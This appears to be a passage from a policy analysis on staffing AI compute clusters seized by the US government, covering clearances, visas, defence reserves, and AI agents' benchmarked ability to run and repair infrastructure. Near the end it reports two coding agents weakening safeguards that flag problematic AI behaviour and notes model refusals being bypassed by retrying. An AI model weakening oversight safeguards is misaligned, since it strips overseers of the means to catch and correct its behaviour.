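Security clearances would limit whom the US government could use to run seized equipment. It normally grants clearances only to US citizens, and a top-secret investigation can take months. Technicians who only replace broken parts might work under escort, but an engineer who fixes a model while it processes military secrets would probably need a clearance.

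Foreign engineers would be easier to keep if the company remained their employer. The H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, ties its holder to one employer, so a government that took over the payroll would need new approvals. Most federal civil service jobs are also closed to foreigners. An H-1B worker who quits usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The deadline could keep some people at work even though no law requires them to stay.

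### Arranging help in advance

Title VII of the DPA lets agencies prepare through the National Defense Executive Reserve, which recruits and trains volunteers from industry to take government posts in an emergency. The reserve is meant for executive positions, so it could provide someone to direct a cluster but not the team to run it.

H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the DPA, would open the reserve to "private persons with unique expertise". The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define the phrase. Reserve units could work on skills shortages and on how government and industry could use new technologies. The bill might make it easier to enrol network engineers, but a Microsoft engineer in the reserve would probably be busy at Microsoft during the same emergency.

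Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, which let competing companies plan together under government supervision with some protection from antitrust claims. Cloud companies could agree to share spare parts, lend one another engineers and document their systems in a common format. Such an agreement would be more useful than the reserve because it could cover whole teams and their equipment.

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which operates outside the Defense Production Act, is a good model. Airlines commit aircraft to the Defense Department in advance and supply the crews, and in return they can compete for the department's peacetime business. In August 2021 the department called up 18 airliners to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan, and the airlines' own pilots flew the planes. A cloud company could similarly commit a cluster along with the staff who already run it.

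### AI agents as replacement engineers

AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, could reduce the number of people a government needs to run seized equipment. OpenAI's September report describes agents as excellent at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. One OpenAI team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers as attendance fell.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. On work that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better agents may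 not explain the whole increase.

Agents could therefore do much of a cluster's routine monitoring, but getting an unfamiliar cluster to serve a model is closer to the work at which they succeeded only a quarter of the time. OpenAI's agents also had help from people who knew its systems. In the months before the September report, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

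The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents, but that choice assumes the other 60% stays.

Tests on live systems show a similar gap between finding a fault and fixing it. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in running business software. The repairs had to last and leave other data intact. The best setup succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. The paper also cites a database test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

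Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, made the job more like a bad day at a real data centre, with about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. Scoring gave equal weight to linking alerts to a fault, locating the cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never completed a repair in time. The test was harsh, since each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. Neither test used an AI training cluster. Stronger agents would probably do better, but they would still need a person to replace a broken chip.

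Someone would also have to supply the agents. A few companies make the strongest ones, and one of those companies might own or rent the seized cluster. Officials could place a rated order for priority access to its agents or buy a competitor's. But the models' safeguards could block the work. In Incident-Arena, models occasionally refused repair work under their cybersecurity rules, though retrying usually solved the problem. Refusals might be more likely for a crew trying to get past the previous owner's passwords, because that looks much more like hacking.

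Officials could avoid relying on a supplier by running a model with published weights on their own machines. But many of the strongest such models are Chinese, and security officials would be reluctant to give one control of a military cluster. American agents carry risks too. In addition to the July break-in, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A government would need experienced engineers to check the agents' work, and few would be available after a hostile takeover.
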